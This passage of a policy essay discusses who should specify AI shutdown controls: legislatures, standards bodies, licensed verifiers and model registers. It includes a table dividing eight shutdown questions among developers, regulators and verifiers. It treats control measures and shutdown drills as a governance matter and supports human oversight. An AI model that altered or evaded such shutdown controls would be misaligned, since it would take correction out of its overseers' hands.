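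Some features are still worth prescribing, because they would apply even if the hosting changed or because everyone gains from doing them the same way. A rule that no model may be able to alter its own shutdown control limits the design without requiring a particular one. A common format for stop commands and confirmations would also be worth prescribing.

### Standards bodies

A standards committee can bring together engineers from rival companies, cloud providers and customers. It can write in more detail than a legislature and revise its work without a vote in Parliament or Congress. Committees writing standards for machines could draw on decades of experience from thousands of manufacturers. Few engineers outside the leading AI developers have had to stop a large model, so an AI committee would get most of its expertise from the companies its standard would apply to. Europe's AI standards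 committee has missed its deadlines, and outsiders still can't easily find out who wrote what.

The White House accord would create a narrower version of such a committee. The signatories agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices", but the accord gives no seat to hospitals, banks or others that a failed or needless shutdown would harm. The companies know enough to agree on a message format in a few weeks, but they also share an interest in a long deadline and an easy test.

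Government could give the job to a public body instead. The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would establish AI standards, metrics and evaluation tools. But a public body could still keep its rules secret. Officials had kept the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and in September 2026 ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. If a shutdown standard stayed secret, a hospital could not find out whether it would get any warning, or how much. A published standard could describe what a control must achieve without revealing how a particular company's control works.

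### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that fell short. California's verification organisations follow a similar idea, and Hadfield was one of the four experts behind the state's recommendations, as CalMatters reported.

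A private verifier is attractive for a kill switch because it can pay engineers what the developers pay them and change its tests every month. The government still decides how much risk the public should bear, which is the decision it is best placed to make. But the details of a test can affect its result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's own advice that even the order of the answer options can change a safety test score. The result of a shutdown test could similarly depend on whether the verifier counts the time from the first alert or from the command.

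If developers can choose their verifier, competition can also push verifiers towards easier tests. From the early 1990s, New Zealand let private certifiers compete with councils to approve buildings. A 2004 law still allowed private firms to do this work but required arrangements to protect consumers. When Layton wrote, 69 councils but no private firms were accredited.

An organisation can face pressure from AI companies even when they do not pay it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. But it relies on them for access and for tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model. A METR employee told California senators about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

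Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The terms have since improved. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), an editor at a Japanese news site, six METR staff have had nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team since October, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. This addresses part of the complaint about independence, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could end it, whereas a statute could make it permanent.

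Anthropic redacted much of METR's November work on the pace of the company's research. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check but argued that the details would have helped others go faster. Publishing the full results of a shutdown test would carry a similar risk, so a verifier should send the details to the regulator and publish only whether the control passed, how long it took and what kinds of fault the test found.

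If the state assigned verifiers, as California's recommendations suggest, this would remove the main source of pressure, but also the competition that is supposed to make regulatory markets better than an ordinary inspectorate. The state could restore some competition by giving more work to more accurate verifiers. For example, it could test them on a practice system with 20 hidden faults and assign more work to a verifier that found 18 than to one that found 11.

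### Principles now, rules later

Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles and adding rules as practice matures. Any of these authors could follow that advice, but there must be a way to ensure that the rules are eventually written. Mumford suggests treating a regulatory regime as an experiment, and asks whether this would have given New Zealand early warning of the weaknesses in its 1991 building law. For a kill switch, the experiment could be a year in which every developer runs monthly drills and reports the times and failures to the regulator. The regulator would then have to set a deadline or explain publicly why it had not.

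Hadfield (2023), in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, proposes an even simpler start. A government would create a register of frontier models and make it illegal to sell, buy or give away an unregistered one. At first, developers would only have to disclose, in confidence, details such as a model's size, training data, known capabilities and safeguards. The agency running the register would build up expertise and could later require particular tests, which would turn the register into a licensing system. Customers would do much of the enforcement, since they would have to check that a model was registered, as banks check their clients.

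Hadfield calls registration an off switch because the government could remove a dangerous model from the register. Removal would cut off the model's income and lawful customers, but it would not stop the servers, end the developer's internal use or recall published weights. Registration would help with a shutdown specification because the regulator would know which models exist and could add the drill records to each model's entry.

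### Dividing the eight questions

A legislature can have different authors write different parts of the specification. Developers know a lot about most of the eight questions, but their interests differ from the public's more on some questions than on others.

| Question | What the developer knows | What its interest favours | Who should write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Which components run the model | Leaving out internal use and training | The legislature lists the activities; the developer matches them to components |
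| Which copies count | Where most copies run | A short list | The legislature sets the scope; the developer keeps the inventory |
| What triggers the stop | The earliest warning signs | Waiting for proof | The regulator sets a minimum; the developer may add earlier triggers |
| Who decides | Which staff are competent and on duty | Keeping the decision with senior managers | The developer names the people; the law protects their authority |
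| How fast | What its systems can achieve | A generous limit | The regulator, using measured drills |
| State after the stop | How the model halts, but little about customers' work | Ending its responsibility at the API | Customers and the regulators of their industries, with the developer |
| Proof that it works | Where the weak points are | Easy tests | The regulator sets the pass mark; a verifier designs and runs the tests |
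| Who may restart | Whether engineers have fixed the fault | Restarting early | The regulator sets the evidence required; a verifier confirms it |

The developer is best placed to decide who gives the shutdown command, since an official can't know which engineers understand the system or who is available at night. The law should add that the person on duty may stop the model without asking a manager, and that the company may not punish that person for stopping it in good faith. Otherwise the plan may name someone who would be afraid to act.

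The developer's conflict of interest is greatest when it decides whether to restart a stopped model. Suppose the model earns $10 million a day, and engineers see a 5% chance that the fault is still there. Three more days of testing would show whether it is, but would cost the developer $30 million. If the fault recurred, the developer would lose $50 million and other people $1 billion. The developer's expected loss from restarting now is only $2.5 million, less than the cost of waiting, so it restarts. But the expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $52.5 million, so it should wait unless the delay would cost its customers more than $22.5 million. The engineers may be the best judges of the risk, but the company still has a financial reason to restart too soon.

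It is less clear who should set the time limit for a shutdown. A regulator needs the developers' figures to set a sensible limit, and developers who expect this have a reason to run their first drills slowly. If five companies report shutdown times of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 45 minutes, a 15-minute limit looks achievable, but all of them might have been able to finish within 5 minutes. Verifiers should therefore run the drills used to set the limit, without announcing them in advance.

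The developer lacks both the knowledge and the motive to specify what should happen after a shutdown. It can't tell which of a hospital's patients would go without a prescription check if its model stopped. The hospital can, but it may put off paying for a backup until the model fails. A health regulator can require the backup, as it can require backup power.

Dividing the work this way has drawbacks. New Zealand's designers, builders and councils each assumed that somebody else was responsible for keeping walls dry, and eight answers from five authors could leave similar gaps. The answers could also conflict. For example, the AI regulator might require all agent activity to end within 15 minutes, while a health regulator might require an agent transferring prescriptions to finish the transfer, which takes 40 minutes. Each author might also wait for the others, as European providers are waiting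 for their standards.

A single author would avoid these problems but create worse ones. A developer writing the whole specification would set its own deadline and approve its own restart, while a regulator would have to describe systems it does not run. The gaps between authors are easier to repair, because the law can make the developer answerable for the whole control, whoever wrote each part, and give one regulator the power to settle conflicts. In the prescription case, that regulator could keep the 15-minute limit for new actions and allow 40 minutes to finish a transfer already under way.

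The law can deal with a regulator's delay by providing a default. If the regulator has not set a shutdown deadline by the day the duty begins, the developer would have to meet the deadline it set itself. A drill that ran over would count as a breach unless the developer reported and repaired the fault. Some developers would choose a lenient deadline, but an inspector could still test it, unlike a requirement to shut down "promptly", and the regulator could see which companies had chosen two days and which had chosen ten minutes.
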